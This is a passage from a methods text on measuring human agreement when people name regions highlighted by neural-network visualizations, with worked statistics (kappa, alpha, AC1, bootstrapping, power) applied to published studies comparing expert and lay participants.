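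For most species, annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Some of these highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear piece of background. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few like them to form a group. Most photographs had at least one named heatmap, but most annotators named every heatmap for fewer than half of the photographs.

The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps they could name. The most common outcome was that all five named a given heatmap, and the next most common was that none did. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured the agreement between two annotators with the Jaccard index, the number of heatmaps both named divided by the number at least one named. If one person names 70 heatmaps, another names 75, and 65 are the same, the index is 65/80 = 0.81. The index averaged 0.79 over all pairs of annotators and all species.

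Agreement on the groups is harder to measure because two people may use different names and make different numbers of groups. The researchers ignored the names at first and compared the contents. Suppose two annotators have both sorted the same 20 heatmaps:

| | B: "open wing" | B: "closed wing" | B: "head" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "wing" | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A: "eye" | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If each group can match only one other, the best pairing is "wing" with "open wing" and "eye" with "head". This covers 7 + 8 = 15 of the 20 heatmaps, so the agreement is 0.75. If a group can match several smaller ones, "wing" can also match "closed wing", and the agreement rises to 1. In the actual study, the average agreement was 0.78 with one match per group and 0.91 with several.

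The comparison can show that people agree even when they use different words. Annotators A and B grouped the same eight heatmaps together, although one wrote "eye" and the other "head". It also distinguishes a disagreement about detail, as with the wings, from a disagreement about which heatmaps belong together. The same calculation would work for two people merging synonyms, since they are also sorting items into groups.

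High agreement can still result from group size alone. If both annotators put 90% of the heatmaps into one large group, those two groups must share at least 80% of all the heatmaps. In one annotator's sorting of Black-capped Vireos, "eye" was the only name for 88% of the photographs, so agreement for that species is weaker evidence that the annotators judged the heatmaps alike than agreement for a species with many groups of similar size. Comparing the result with the agreement between randomly shuffled groups of the same sizes would show how much comes from size alone.

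The researchers then compared the names of matched groups. When each group had a single partner, the names meant the same thing for 57% of the heatmaps in those matches, even with pairs such as "beak" and "nose" accepted. The figure was 98% for the Red-winged Blackbird but only 35% for the Black-capped Vireo. When the researchers also accepted names that partly overlapped, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", the average rose to 98%. This looser rule is very generous, because "wing and eye" would also match "eye". The 57% is more informative, and it is well below the 78% agreement on the groups themselves, which means people sorted the heatmaps more consistently than they named them.

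Sorting takes much more effort than typing a word, which may be why there were only five annotators. Sorting could work well as a pilot to find out whether people see the same distinctions before a larger panel names them.

### How much agreement to expect

Researchers can't expect every participant to type the same word, because people often give different names even to photographs of everyday objects. In *THINGSplus*, at least 20 workers saw each photograph, and on average about 70% of the answers matched the photograph's most common name (the article gives both 70% and 73%). Agreement reached 90% for only a quarter of the photographs.

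These conditions were favourable because the photographs showed whole objects without highlighting, and the database already excluded objects that people named inconsistently. It also left out robins, because people kept calling them "bird". However, the researchers corrected spelling but counted synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" as different names, which lowered the figure. A naming study should therefore compare the 70% with its own result from before merging synonyms, since merged answers can exceed it.

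In the ACE naming test, an average of 56% of participants used the most common word or one of its synonyms, and the two most common words together covered 77% of the answers. This is fairly good agreement for pieces of photographs. But the 56% figure includes synonyms, so the real gap from ordinary object naming, where the figure is 70%, is larger than 14 points.

Researchers can also measure the highest agreement to expect from their own panel by adding a few photographs in which a plain outline marks an ear, a paw or a muzzle. They ask the same question about these photographs, with the same form and language, and have the same people merge the answers. If 80% of the panel give the same name to an outlined muzzle and 60% give the same name to a region highlighted by the network, agreement on the highlighted region is three quarters of what this panel achieves when the region is unmistakable.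 If only 55% agree on the outlined muzzle, the problem lies in the vocabulary or the merging rules, and the researchers should fix it before drawing conclusions about the network's visualizations.

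## Calculating agreement and variability

After merging the labels, researchers have vote counts for each set of pictures, such as 12 for "eye" and 8 for "muzzle". They can summarize these counts in several ways, and agreement can look strong or absent depending on which they choose.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | How many people gave the most common label? | Votes on one set of pictures |
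| Pairwise agreement | How likely are two people to give the same label? | Votes on one set from at least two people |
| Entropy (H) | How widely do the answers spread over different labels? | Votes on one set, including the rare answers |
| Fleiss' kappa | Do people agree more on each set than the labels' overall popularity would predict? | Several sets with the same number of answers each |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same question, with some answers missing | Several sets with at least two answers each |
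| Gwet's AC1 | How much agreement is left after removing lucky guesses, if lopsided answers mean that few people guessed? | One or more sets and a fixed number of options |

### Votes on one set of pictures

Suppose 24 people name the bright region in a set of cat pictures, and 12 say eye, 8 say muzzle, 3 say ear and 1 says forehead.

The modal share is the number of votes for the most common label divided by all votes, here 12/24 = 50%. The term comes from psychologists who study how people name pictures and call the most common answer the "modal name". *North-American Norms for Name Disagreement* traces "modal name" to Snodgrass and Vanderwart, who had people name 260 line drawings.

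Pairwise agreement is the probability that two participants drawn at random gave the same label. If *N* people vote and nₖ of them choose label *k*, the formula is:

pairwise agreement = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

In the example, this is (12×11 + 8×7 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (24×23) = 194/552 = 0.35.

Entropy measures how varied the answers are. The mathematician Claude Shannon developed it for messages, and Snodgrass and Vanderwart brought it into picture naming as the H statistic. With pₖ as the share of people who gave label *k*, *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English* gives the formula as:

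H = Σₖ pₖ log₂(1/pₖ)

H is measured in bits. It is 0 if everyone gives the same name, 1 if answers are split evenly between two names, and 2 if they are split evenly among four. In the example, the four labels contribute about 0.50, 0.53, 0.38 and 0.19 bits, and the unrounded values add up to 1.59. The answers are about as varied as an even split among three names.

The next table shows why the modal share is not enough. In all three cases half the panel answered "eye".

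| Votes of 24 people | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| eye 12, muzzle 12 | 50% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| eye 12, muzzle 8, ear 3, forehead 1 | 50% | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| eye 12, and twelve other labels with one vote each | 50% | 0.24 | 2.79 |

The first case has two clear candidates, while the last has one candidate and a lot of scatter. *Polish norms for a set of colored drawings of 168 objects* describes the same weakness in the modal share, which makes agreement look too low when people use only two names about equally often. Snodgrass and Vanderwart proposed H for this reason.

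Entropy (H) is more sensitive to rare answers than pairwise agreement is. *Revisiting Snodgrass and Vanderwart in photograph form* gives a hypothetical example of two photographs of the moon that 90% of people call "moon". The remaining 10% all say "planet" for the first photograph but use three different names for the second. If those three names are equally common, H is 0.47 for the first photograph and 0.63 for the second, while pairwise agreement is 0.82 and 0.81. In a small panel, some rare answers will be typing errors or careless replies, so H also depends more on how well the researchers cleaned the data.

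The modal share is also biased upward, because researchers pick the winning label after seeing the votes. If 24 people chose at random from 13 options, each option would get just under two votes on average, but the winner would get about four. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, and its expected value here would be 1/13, or about 0.08.

Published figures may also use different totals. *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement* quotes French results in which only 21% of people gave the most common name for an anteater, with an H of 1.78. Those two numbers cannot come from the same set of answers, because H is at least 2.25 if no name has more than 21%. The percentage probably covers everybody, while H leaves out people who didn't know. *Timed picture naming norms* calculates the two figures this way, which is reasonable as long as the researchers state both totals.

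### When one option becomes three

The list of options can change all three measures. If the form in the first example had offered "eye", "between the eyes" and "below the eyes", as the 2023 study's list did, the 12 people who answered "eye" might have split 5, 4 and 3 among those options.

| | One eye option | Three eye options |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | eye, 12 votes | muzzle, 8 votes |
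| Modal share | 50% | 33% |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Entropy | 1.59 bits | 2.37 bits |

Pairwise agreement is now (5×4 + 4×3 + 3×2 + 8×7 + 3×2 + 1×0)/552 = 100/552. This is about half its previous value, and the cluster has a new name, although the participants' judgments of what is bright are the same as before.

One remedy is to give partial credit for neighbouring labels. The 24 people form 276 pairs, of which 50 gave identical answers and 47 chose two different eye options. If those 47 count as half a match, agreement is (50 + 23.5)/276 = 0.27. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures for text annotation, Artstein and Poesio suggest that weighted coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better, but warn that weights make the result even harder to interpret. Choosing the weights requires judgement about anatomy and language,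 so researchers should fix them before seeing the votes and also report the unweighted figure.

### Correcting for chance

People who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Chance-corrected coefficients remove the agreement expected from guessing and rescale the rest:

coefficient = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is the pairwise agreement averaged over all sets of pictures, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Pe.

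*Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extends an earlier coefficient for two people to larger panels. Its Pe, the agreement expected by chance, is Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is label *k*'s share of all the answers in the study. This is how often two people would match if they ignored the pictures and drew their labels at random from those answers. Every set of pictures needs the same number of answers, but different people can answer for different sets.

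Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. For labels without an order, Dₒ is the share of pairs that disagree within the sets. Dₑ is the share that would disagree if all *n* answers in the study were shuffled:

Dₑ = 1 − Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here nₖ is the number of answers with label *k* in the whole study. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people label 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible answers are missing. One item has only one answer, which is excluded because there is no other answer to compare it with. Alpha for the remaining 40 answers is 0.74.

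Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly identical with complete data but can differ clearly when answers are missing. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) compared them on simulated answers in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. When they deleted half the answers at random, alpha was off by less than 1% on average, while Fleiss' kappa, which has to discard every incomplete item, was more than 20% too low. In a naming study, people are more likely to skip the pictures they cannot name, and neither coefficient corrects for that.

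Gwet introduced AC1 because kappa can be very low even when people agree almost all the time. With *q* answer options, Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, sets:

Pe = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (*q* − 1)

Researchers cannot use kappa or alpha to judge a single set of pictures. If the 24 votes in the first example were the whole study, the pool of labels would contain only that set's labels. Kappa would then be −1/23, or about −0.04, and alpha would be 0, however the votes were divided. The exception is a unanimous vote, for which neither coefficient is defined.

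AC1 works for a single set, but its value depends on the number of options. For the votes 12, 8, 3 and 1, AC1 is 0.32 if the form listed 13 options and 0.18 if it listed only the four that people used. A researcher could therefore raise AC1 by adding options that nobody would choose. Free text has no fixed number of options to put into the formula.

### Agreement in the 2023 study's choice between networks

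Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues published the votes on each of the eight comparisons in the task where participants chose between a normal and a biased network. The table adds the pairwise agreement for each comparison. The agreement figures and coefficients in this example are calculated from the published votes and do not appear in the article.

| Comparison | Computer experts choosing the normal network (of 11) | Pairwise agreement | Lay participants choosing the normal network (of 13) | Pairwise agreement |
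|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.56 | 9 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.56 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.67 | 9 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.00 | 13 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.67 | 9 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.46 |
| All | 73 of 88 | 0.71 | 76 of 104 | 0.63 |

For the computer experts, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In comparison 0, eight people chose the normal network and three the biased one. Of the 55 possible pairs of people, 28 agreed on the normal network and 3 on the biased one, so agreement is 31/55 = 0.56.
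2. The average over all eight comparisons is Pa = 0.7136.
3. The normal network received 73/88 = 0.8295 of the votes and the biased one 0.1705.
4. For Fleiss' kappa, Pe = 0.8295² + 0.1705² = 0.7172. Kappa is (0.7136 − 0.7172)/(1 − 0.7172) = −0.01.
5. For AC1 with two options, Pe = 2 × 0.8295 × 0.1705 = 0.283. AC1 is (0.714 − 0.283)/(1 − 0.283) = 0.60.

For the lay participants, the observed agreement (Pa) is 0.628 and the normal network's share is 76/104 = 0.731. The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.607 for kappa and 0.393 for AC1.

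| | Computer experts | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

With two options, raw pairwise agreement cannot fall much below one half. For 13 people the minimum is 0.46, which the lay participants reached in comparison 7, where they split 6 to 7. Agreement also does not measure accuracy, since two people who both choose the biased network count as a match.

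### Why kappa is near zero when most people agree

If each computer expert had ignored the pictures and picked the normal network with a probability of 83%, two of them would have agreed 71.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as they actually did. Kappa is therefore near zero. It measures whether people's answers change together from one item to the next, and here the best answer was the same every time.

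This is a poor description of guessing in this task. Nobody told the participants which network was normal, so they could not have favoured it without looking at the pictures. Someone who guessed would have picked it half the time. With Pe set to 0.5, the coefficient is 0.43 for the computer experts and 0.26 for the lay participants. Gwet calls this version the G-index; it sets Pe to one divided by the number of options.

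Recording the same answers differently would also change kappa. Suppose the normal network had been on the left in comparisons 0 to 3 and on the right in the others, and the researchers had recorded "left" or "right". The computer experts would have chosen left 43 times out of 88, so Pe would be about 0.50 and kappa would be 0.43 instead of −0.01.

Kappa can be low even when people agree on almost every case, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In Gwet's example, two people sort 125 cases into positive and negative. Both call 118 cases positive, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but the two-person version of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

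To get this result, Gwet assumes that each answer is either certain and correct or a random guess, with guesses spread evenly over the options. A lopsided set of answers therefore means that few of them were guesses. In the 2023 study, 17% of the computer experts' answers were for the biased network. If those were all wrong guesses, there must have been as many right guesses, so 34% of the answers were guesses. The chance that at least one of two people guesses and their answers still match is then 28%, which is the Pe in step 5.

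The assumption is questionable for both tasks in the 2023 study. Some participants may have confidently preferred the biased network because its pictures looked tidier, and Gwet's model does not allow for confident mistakes. In the naming task, a shared habit of answering "eye" would count under AC1 as evidence that people knew the answer.

Gwet tested AC1 on simulated data in which 95% of cases were positive. Its average error was at most about 2%, while kappa and a related coefficient were 32% to 63% too low. But Gwet simulated the raters' guessing with the same model that AC1 is based on, so the test shows only that AC1 works if that model is right.

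The choice of coefficient can also change the verbal grade that researchers give a result. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same ratings by one pair of clinicians. It notes that the first is "moderate" and the second "substantial" on Landis and Koch's widely used scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients are not comparable and that the scale does not suit AC1.

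*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar coefficient when more than 60% of cases fall into one category. For a naming study, it is safer to publish the votes and the pairwise agreement first, and then add a coefficient if the researchers explain why its assumptions about guessing fit the task.

### How certain is the figure?

The uncertainty is easy to calculate for a single cluster. If 12 of 24 people answer "eye", a standard 95% interval for the share runs from 31% to 69%. The uncertainty of an average over several clusters is harder to calculate because it depends on both who took part and which clusters they saw.

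Agreement scores can depend a good deal on who does the rating. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, describes nine psychologists who sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development. Kappa was 0.62 for the whole panel, 0.69 without one psychologist, and 0.60 without another. Leaving out two at a time gave values between about 0.59 and 0.72.

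Researchers can estimate both sources of uncertainty by resampling, also called bootstrapping. They treat the participants and clusters they have as a stand-in for all those they might have had, and draw new samples from them:

1. Arrange the answers in a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each cluster.
2. Draw 24 participants at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
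3. Draw 12 clusters in the same way, keeping the cat and dog answers for a cluster together.
4. Build a new grid from these rows and columns. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates, if a participant comes up twice and an item three times, that participant's answer for the item appears six times.
5. Calculate the average pairwise agreement, without counting a participant's copies as agreeing with each other.
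6. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

The exclusion of self-matches in step 5 is easy to forget. *Individuals who see the good in the bad engage distinctive default network*, a brain-imaging study that compared participants with one another, dropped them for the same reason. With 24 participants, one pair in 24 would, on average, match a person with a copy of themselves. Counting those pairs would raise an agreement of 0.35 to about 0.38.

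*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes resampling rows and columns separately, which is an approximate method. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that the statistician McCullagh proved no exact bootstrap exists for such data and showed that separate resampling slightly overstates the uncertainty. However, those results concern simple averages in large tables. With only 12 clusters, the interval could just as well be too narrow, and Zapf and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 50 items.

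Statistics software may offer other confidence intervals, but two of them are unsuitable here. Fleiss derived his formula for the case where people agree no more than chance, so it does not measure precision when they agree more than that. Krippendorff's resampling procedure does not keep each item's answers together. When Zapf and colleagues tried it on simulated data, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. They recommend a procedure that resamples items but not people, so its interval applies only to the same panel.

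The 2023 article gives totals for each comparison but not each person's answers, so readers cannot resample the participants. Resampling only the eight comparisons gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.84 around the computer experts' agreement of 0.71. This interval is already wide, and it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling participants. A spreadsheet with one anonymous row per participant would let readers resample both participants and comparisons.

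An interval that accounts for variation among clusters also requires that the researchers chose the clusters more or less at random. If they picked the clearest six from each network, the interval applies to other clear clusters, not to the network as a whole.

### Averages can hide rival names

Suppose two studies each have ten clusters and 24 participants. In the first, 20 people agree on a name for each of five clusters and 21 agree for each of the other five, while the rest all choose the same alternative. In the second, everyone agrees on five clusters and splits 12 to 12 between two names on each of the other five. Average pairwise agreement is 0.74 in both studies.

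In the first study, most participants agree on one name for each of the ten clusters, and a few dissent. In the second, they agree on one name for five clusters and split between two names for the other five. Readers can't see this difference from the average alone, so researchers should publish the votes for every cluster, or at least the two most common labels with their counts. The 2023 study's comparisons show a milder version of this problem, since the lay participants' average of 0.63 includes one unanimous choice and one near-even split.

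### When disagreement is information

When participants give different names to the same visualization, the difference can come from the words, the people or the network. *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement* cites British research that separates several causes of disagreement in ordinary picture naming. Some people shorten or extend a name, as with "TV" and "television", some objects have more than one correct name, and some people mistake the object for a similar one. The first two causes mostly add noise to a naming study, and merging synonyms removes much of it.

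If the rival names refer to different parts of the animal, the cluster may respond to both parts. This seems to have happened in the 2023 study's check of single pictures, where one ResNet-18 cluster received the label "muzzle" for four of its ten photographs and "eyes" for three. Choosing one of these names for the whole cluster would hide this split.

Researchers can find out whether the highlight moves from one photograph to another by asking the panel to label each photograph separately. Suppose the pooled answers for eight cat photographs are half "eye" and half "muzzle", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. In the two extreme cases, either the panel splits evenly on every photograph, or everyone answers "eye" for four photographs and "muzzle" for the other four.

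| Answers of 24 people | Entropy of the pooled answers | Average entropy within a photograph | Fleiss' kappa across photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say "eye" for four photographs and "muzzle" for the other four | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| They divide 12 to 12 on every photograph | 1 | 1 | −0.04 |

In the first row, people agree perfectly about each picture, and the disagreement comes from the highlighting. The researchers should give the cluster two names or try splitting it into smaller groups of filters. In the second row, people can interpret each picture in two ways.

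Kappa is useful here because the right answer can differ between photographs, unlike in the choice between networks. If the highlight always fell on the eye and everyone said so, kappa would be undefined, and the votes would be better evidence.

Researchers can show some of the pictures that divide the panel to the same people again a week later. Participants who switch between "eye" and "muzzle" were probably unsure or guessing. If most participants repeat their first answer, they have a stable way of reading the picture, although some may just remember what they said.

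## Choosing the panel and comparing experts with lay participants

Training affects what people notice in a picture and which words they have for it, so a comparison of experts with non-experts means little unless the researchers say what the experts are trained in. At least four kinds of knowledge can matter in a naming study, and a participant can have one without the others.

| Kind of expertise | Someone who has it | How it could change a label |
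|---|---|---|
| Computing in general | A web developer | Few different words, but perhaps more confidence with technical pictures |
| Neural networks | A researcher who trains image classifiers | "Fine stripes" instead of "whiskers", from knowing that filters often respond to textures |
| The visualization method | Someone who has used Ms-IV | "Eye" instead of "eye and muzzle", from knowing that the square patches spill over |
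| The pictured subject | A dog breeder | "Stop", the breeder's word for the dip between forehead and muzzle, instead of "between the eyes" |

The effects in the last column are predictions, but they show why one label for all experts is too coarse. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues separated their participants only by the first kind of expertise. They do not say how many of the 11 computer experts had worked with neural networks. If most had, their knowledge that networks take shortcuts may explain why the group scored better at choosing the normal network, but this explanation fails if few had.

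Some evidence suggests that familiarity with computing matters by itself. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a case study in which people with and without technical knowledge of computing judged the same explanations differently, mainly in how confident they felt and how understandable they found the explanations. This was only a hint from qualitative data, and the paper proposes user studies to compare such groups.

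Groups that differ in computing knowledge usually differ in other ways too. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier work in which gender and educational background affected which explanations people preferred and how much they trusted them. If the computer experts in a study are mostly men with master's degrees and the lay participants are not, a difference between the groups' results could be due to computing knowledge, gender or education.

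### Subject experts use more specific names

Tanaka and Taylor's *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991) showed that people who know a subject well name things in it more specifically. The study compared dog experts with bird experts. Bird experts were more likely to call a picture "robin" than "bird" but named dogs less precisely, and dog experts did the reverse. The difference came from knowledge of the subject, since the same people used ordinary names outside their own field.

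Experts' use of specialist terms can lower agreement in a naming study even if everyone sees the same thing. Suppose 12 lay participants and 12 birdwatchers look at a highlighted stripe on a woodpecker's head. All the lay participants and six of the birdwatchers write "red stripe", and the other six birdwatchers write "malar stripe". Pairwise agreement is (18×17 + 6×5)/(24×23) = 0.61, compared with 1 among the lay participants alone.

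Merging "malar stripe" into "red stripe" restores full agreement but loses the stripe's position, which "malar" specifies. It is better to keep both levels. Before seeing the answers, researchers can draw up a small hierarchy, such as malar stripe, head marking and head, and then report agreement at each level. If the birdwatchers agree only at the level of "head", they may be looking at different marks.

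Whether a label is correct can also depend on subject knowledge. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, gave 33 people a name, such as "snake" or "Virgin Mary", and asked them to mark the matching region in a painting. They then ranked seven saliency maps of the painting by how well each matched their marks. The maps came from the image-text model CLIP. About 63% of participants had basic knowledge of art history, 22% had intermediate knowledge, and the rest described themselves as advanced or expert.

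Participants with basic knowledge preferred the CLIP Surgery method and the others slightly preferred LeGrad, but expertise had no statistically significant effect on the rankings. Participants still made mistakes that a specialist would probably have avoided. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, they often marked two other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. In a painting of a goldsmith's shop, far fewer people marked the red wedding girdle on the ledge than the belt around a woman's hips. Expertise may therefore matter for particular pictures without changing which visualization method ranks best. The study was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of expertise, since nearly two thirds of its participants were at the same level and it had no group without art history training.

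Most people know enough to name the parts of a cat or dog, but not what a chest X-ray shows. A lay participant might write "white patch" for a highlighted area that one radiologist calls "consolidation" (a region where fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung) and another calls "opacity", a broader term for any abnormally white area. A lay panel could all agree on "white patch" without telling a doctor anything useful. In such fields, researchers need subject experts to name what is highlighted, and they need to take the hierarchy of terms from the field too.

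Subject experts may name the feature they would look for instead of the one highlighted. An ornithologist, for example, knows which mark distinguishes two similar species and may name it whenever the highlight comes close to it. The study should therefore include some photographs in which the mark is visible but lies outside the highlight. If the experts still name it, they are reporting how they would identify the bird.

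### The ten-point gap in the 2023 study

The computer experts chose the normal network over the biased one in 83% of their 88 answers, and the lay participants in 73% of their 104. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues did not test the difference, but their published votes allow a rough test. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

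z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the share in the two groups combined. This gives z = 0.099/0.060, or about 1.6. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time (a p-value of 0.10), so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Even this figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the formula assumes 192 separate people. In fact, 24 people gave eight answers each, and somebody who misunderstood the question probably got several of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by

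1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With eight answers each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.7. The 192 answers are then worth only about 113 independent ones, and p rises to 0.21. The real correlation is unknown because the article doesn't list each person's answers.

A different test, a paired *t*-test on the eight differences, makes the gap look significant (p = 0.03). The computer experts were ahead in six of the eight comparisons, level in one and behind in one. But this test treats the eight comparisons as the random sample and the 24 people as fixed, so the result suggests only that these computer experts would also beat these lay participants on other pairs of pictures. It doesn't show that computer experts in general would do better, because one confused lay participant could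 have lowered the lay group's share in as many as seven of the eight comparisons. With the individual answers, researchers could fit a mixed-effects logistic regression, which allows for differences between people and between pictures at the same time.

The claim that lay people can do the task at all is better supported, because their 73% stays well above guessing even with a generous allowance for repeated answers. The data don't establish whether lay people do as well as computer experts.

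### How large a gap could 24 people reveal?

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With one yes-or-no question, 11 people in one group and 13 in the other, a standard approximation gives 80% power only if the true shares answering yes are about as far apart as 50% and 96%. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, has only about 70% power for that gap. If half of all lay people and three quarters of all computer experts would call a highlight "muzzle", the difference would be important, but a panel of this size would usually miss it.

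Recruiting more people increases statistical power more than asking each person more questions. To detect a true difference between 83% and 73% with 80% power, researchers need about 265 independent answers per group. If each person answers eight questions and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, they need about 57 people per group, roughly five times as many as the 2023 study had.

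Small groups also produce false positives if researchers test enough pictures. The naming task had 12 clusters and two animals, which would allow 24 comparisons between the groups. If the groups were identical and the tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 71%. Researchers should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, such as the average difference over all clusters, and treat results for single clusters as ideas to test in a later study.

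### The mix of people can decide the result

The last of the eight comparisons shows what pooling can hide.

| Comparison 7 | Chose the normal network | Chose the biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Computer experts | 8 | 3 |
| Lay participants | 6 | 7 |
| Everyone | 14 | 10 |

The panel as a whole chose the normal network only because it contained so many computer experts. If each group still split its votes in the same proportions, a panel of 22 computer experts and two lay participants would, on average, give the normal network about 17 of its 24 votes. A panel of two computer experts and 22 lay participants would give it slightly fewer than 12, putting the biased network ahead.

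This was the widest gap among the eight comparisons, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.24, so it does not show that lay people prefer the biased network here. The pooled result, 14 to 10, does not represent any particular population either, because computer experts made up 46% of the panel, a far larger share than among the people who might one day use such a visualization.

To describe a particular population, researchers can weight each group's result by its share of that population. If 5% of the intended users work in computing, the estimate for the normal network in this comparison is 0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 46%, or about 47%. This estimate is only as precise as the result for the largest group, which here comes from 13 people. A study meant for the general public should therefore focus its recruiting on lay participants.

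### No difference found is not the same as no difference

Researchers often report a non-significant test as "experts and lay participants agreed". With few participants, a non-significant result is almost guaranteed, so a researcher who wanted to show that the groups were alike could recruit fewer people.

An equivalence test removes this incentive. Before collecting data, the researchers decide how large a difference would be too small to matter, for instance 10 percentage points in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points, they can call the groups equivalent within that margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

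For the 2023 choice task, the interval runs from about 0 to 20 points in favour of the computer experts, even if all answers are treated as independent. Because it extends well beyond the 10-point margin, the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Showing equivalence within 10 points would take about 295 independent answers per group if both groups really chose the normal network 78% of the time. With eight answers per person and the same correlation as before, that is about 63 people per group.

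The margin should depend on the study's purpose. If the researchers want to know whether cheaper lay participants can replace specialists, they might accept a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of people who choose the leading label. They would also want both groups to have the same leading label for nearly every set of pictures.

### Comparing names between groups

In the choice task, one answer was correct, so the groups could be compared by their scores. Names need another measure. A simple one is the probability that a randomly chosen computer expert and a randomly chosen lay participant give the same label. If *aₖ* computer experts and *bₖ* lay participants choose label *k*, it is

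between-group agreement = Σₖ *aₖbₖ* / (*n*₁*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose the votes for one set of cat pictures look like this:

| | Muzzle | Mouth | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 computer experts | 8 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 13 lay participants | 4 | 9 | 0.54 |

Agreement between the groups is (8×4 + 3×9)/(11×13) = 0.41. People agree less with members of the other group than with members of their own, which suggests the groups use different names.

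To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers can shuffle the group labels. They keep the 24 answers, randomly label 11 of the participants "computer experts", and recalculate the between-group agreement. They repeat this several thousand times and count how often the agreement is 0.41 or lower. In this example, that happens about 10% of the time, even though the most common name differs between the two groups. If participants name several sets of pictures, each participant's answers should stay together during the shuffling, because answers from the same person are not independent.

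If the groups' labels differ, the next step is to find out whether the groups differ in vocabulary or in what they see. Researchers can show each group the other's most common label and ask whether it fits the highlight. If lay participants accept "muzzle" and computer experts accept "mouth", the two groups probably see the same area. If each group rejects the other's label, they are reading the picture differently.

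### Experts and lay people predicted CNN responses about equally well

Borowski and colleagues compared experts with lay participants in their prediction task, in which people pick the photograph that strongly activates a feature map. They expected the experts to do better. The ten experts all knew CNNs, and most were familiar with feature visualization, which generates artificial images that activate part of a network as strongly as possible. The experts and the thirteen lay participants saw the same images, and each person completed 160 main trials.

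Half of the trials used these artificial images as examples and half used real photographs. The type of example made a large difference (F(1, 21) = 230.2, p < 0.001). In the condition with the most examples, accuracy was 72% with artificial images and 91% with photographs. Expertise made no significant difference (F(1, 21) = 0.6, p = 0.44), and experts did not benefit significantly more or less from the photographs than lay participants did (F(1, 21) = 0.4, p = 0.53).

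The many trials measured each person's accuracy well, but only 23 people took part. F compares the difference between the groups with the variation among people within them, and chance alone would produce a value near 1. An F of 0.6 means the observed gap was about three quarters of its standard error, so the 95% interval runs from a gap in the opposite direction to one nearly four times as large as the observed gap. With groups of 10 and 13, the test had 80% power only for a difference of at least about 1.2 between-person standard deviations, which is large. The result makes a very large advantage for experts unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

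Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts into three levels:

1. They knew CNNs but not feature visualization.
2. They had heard or read about feature visualization.
3. They had used it themselves.

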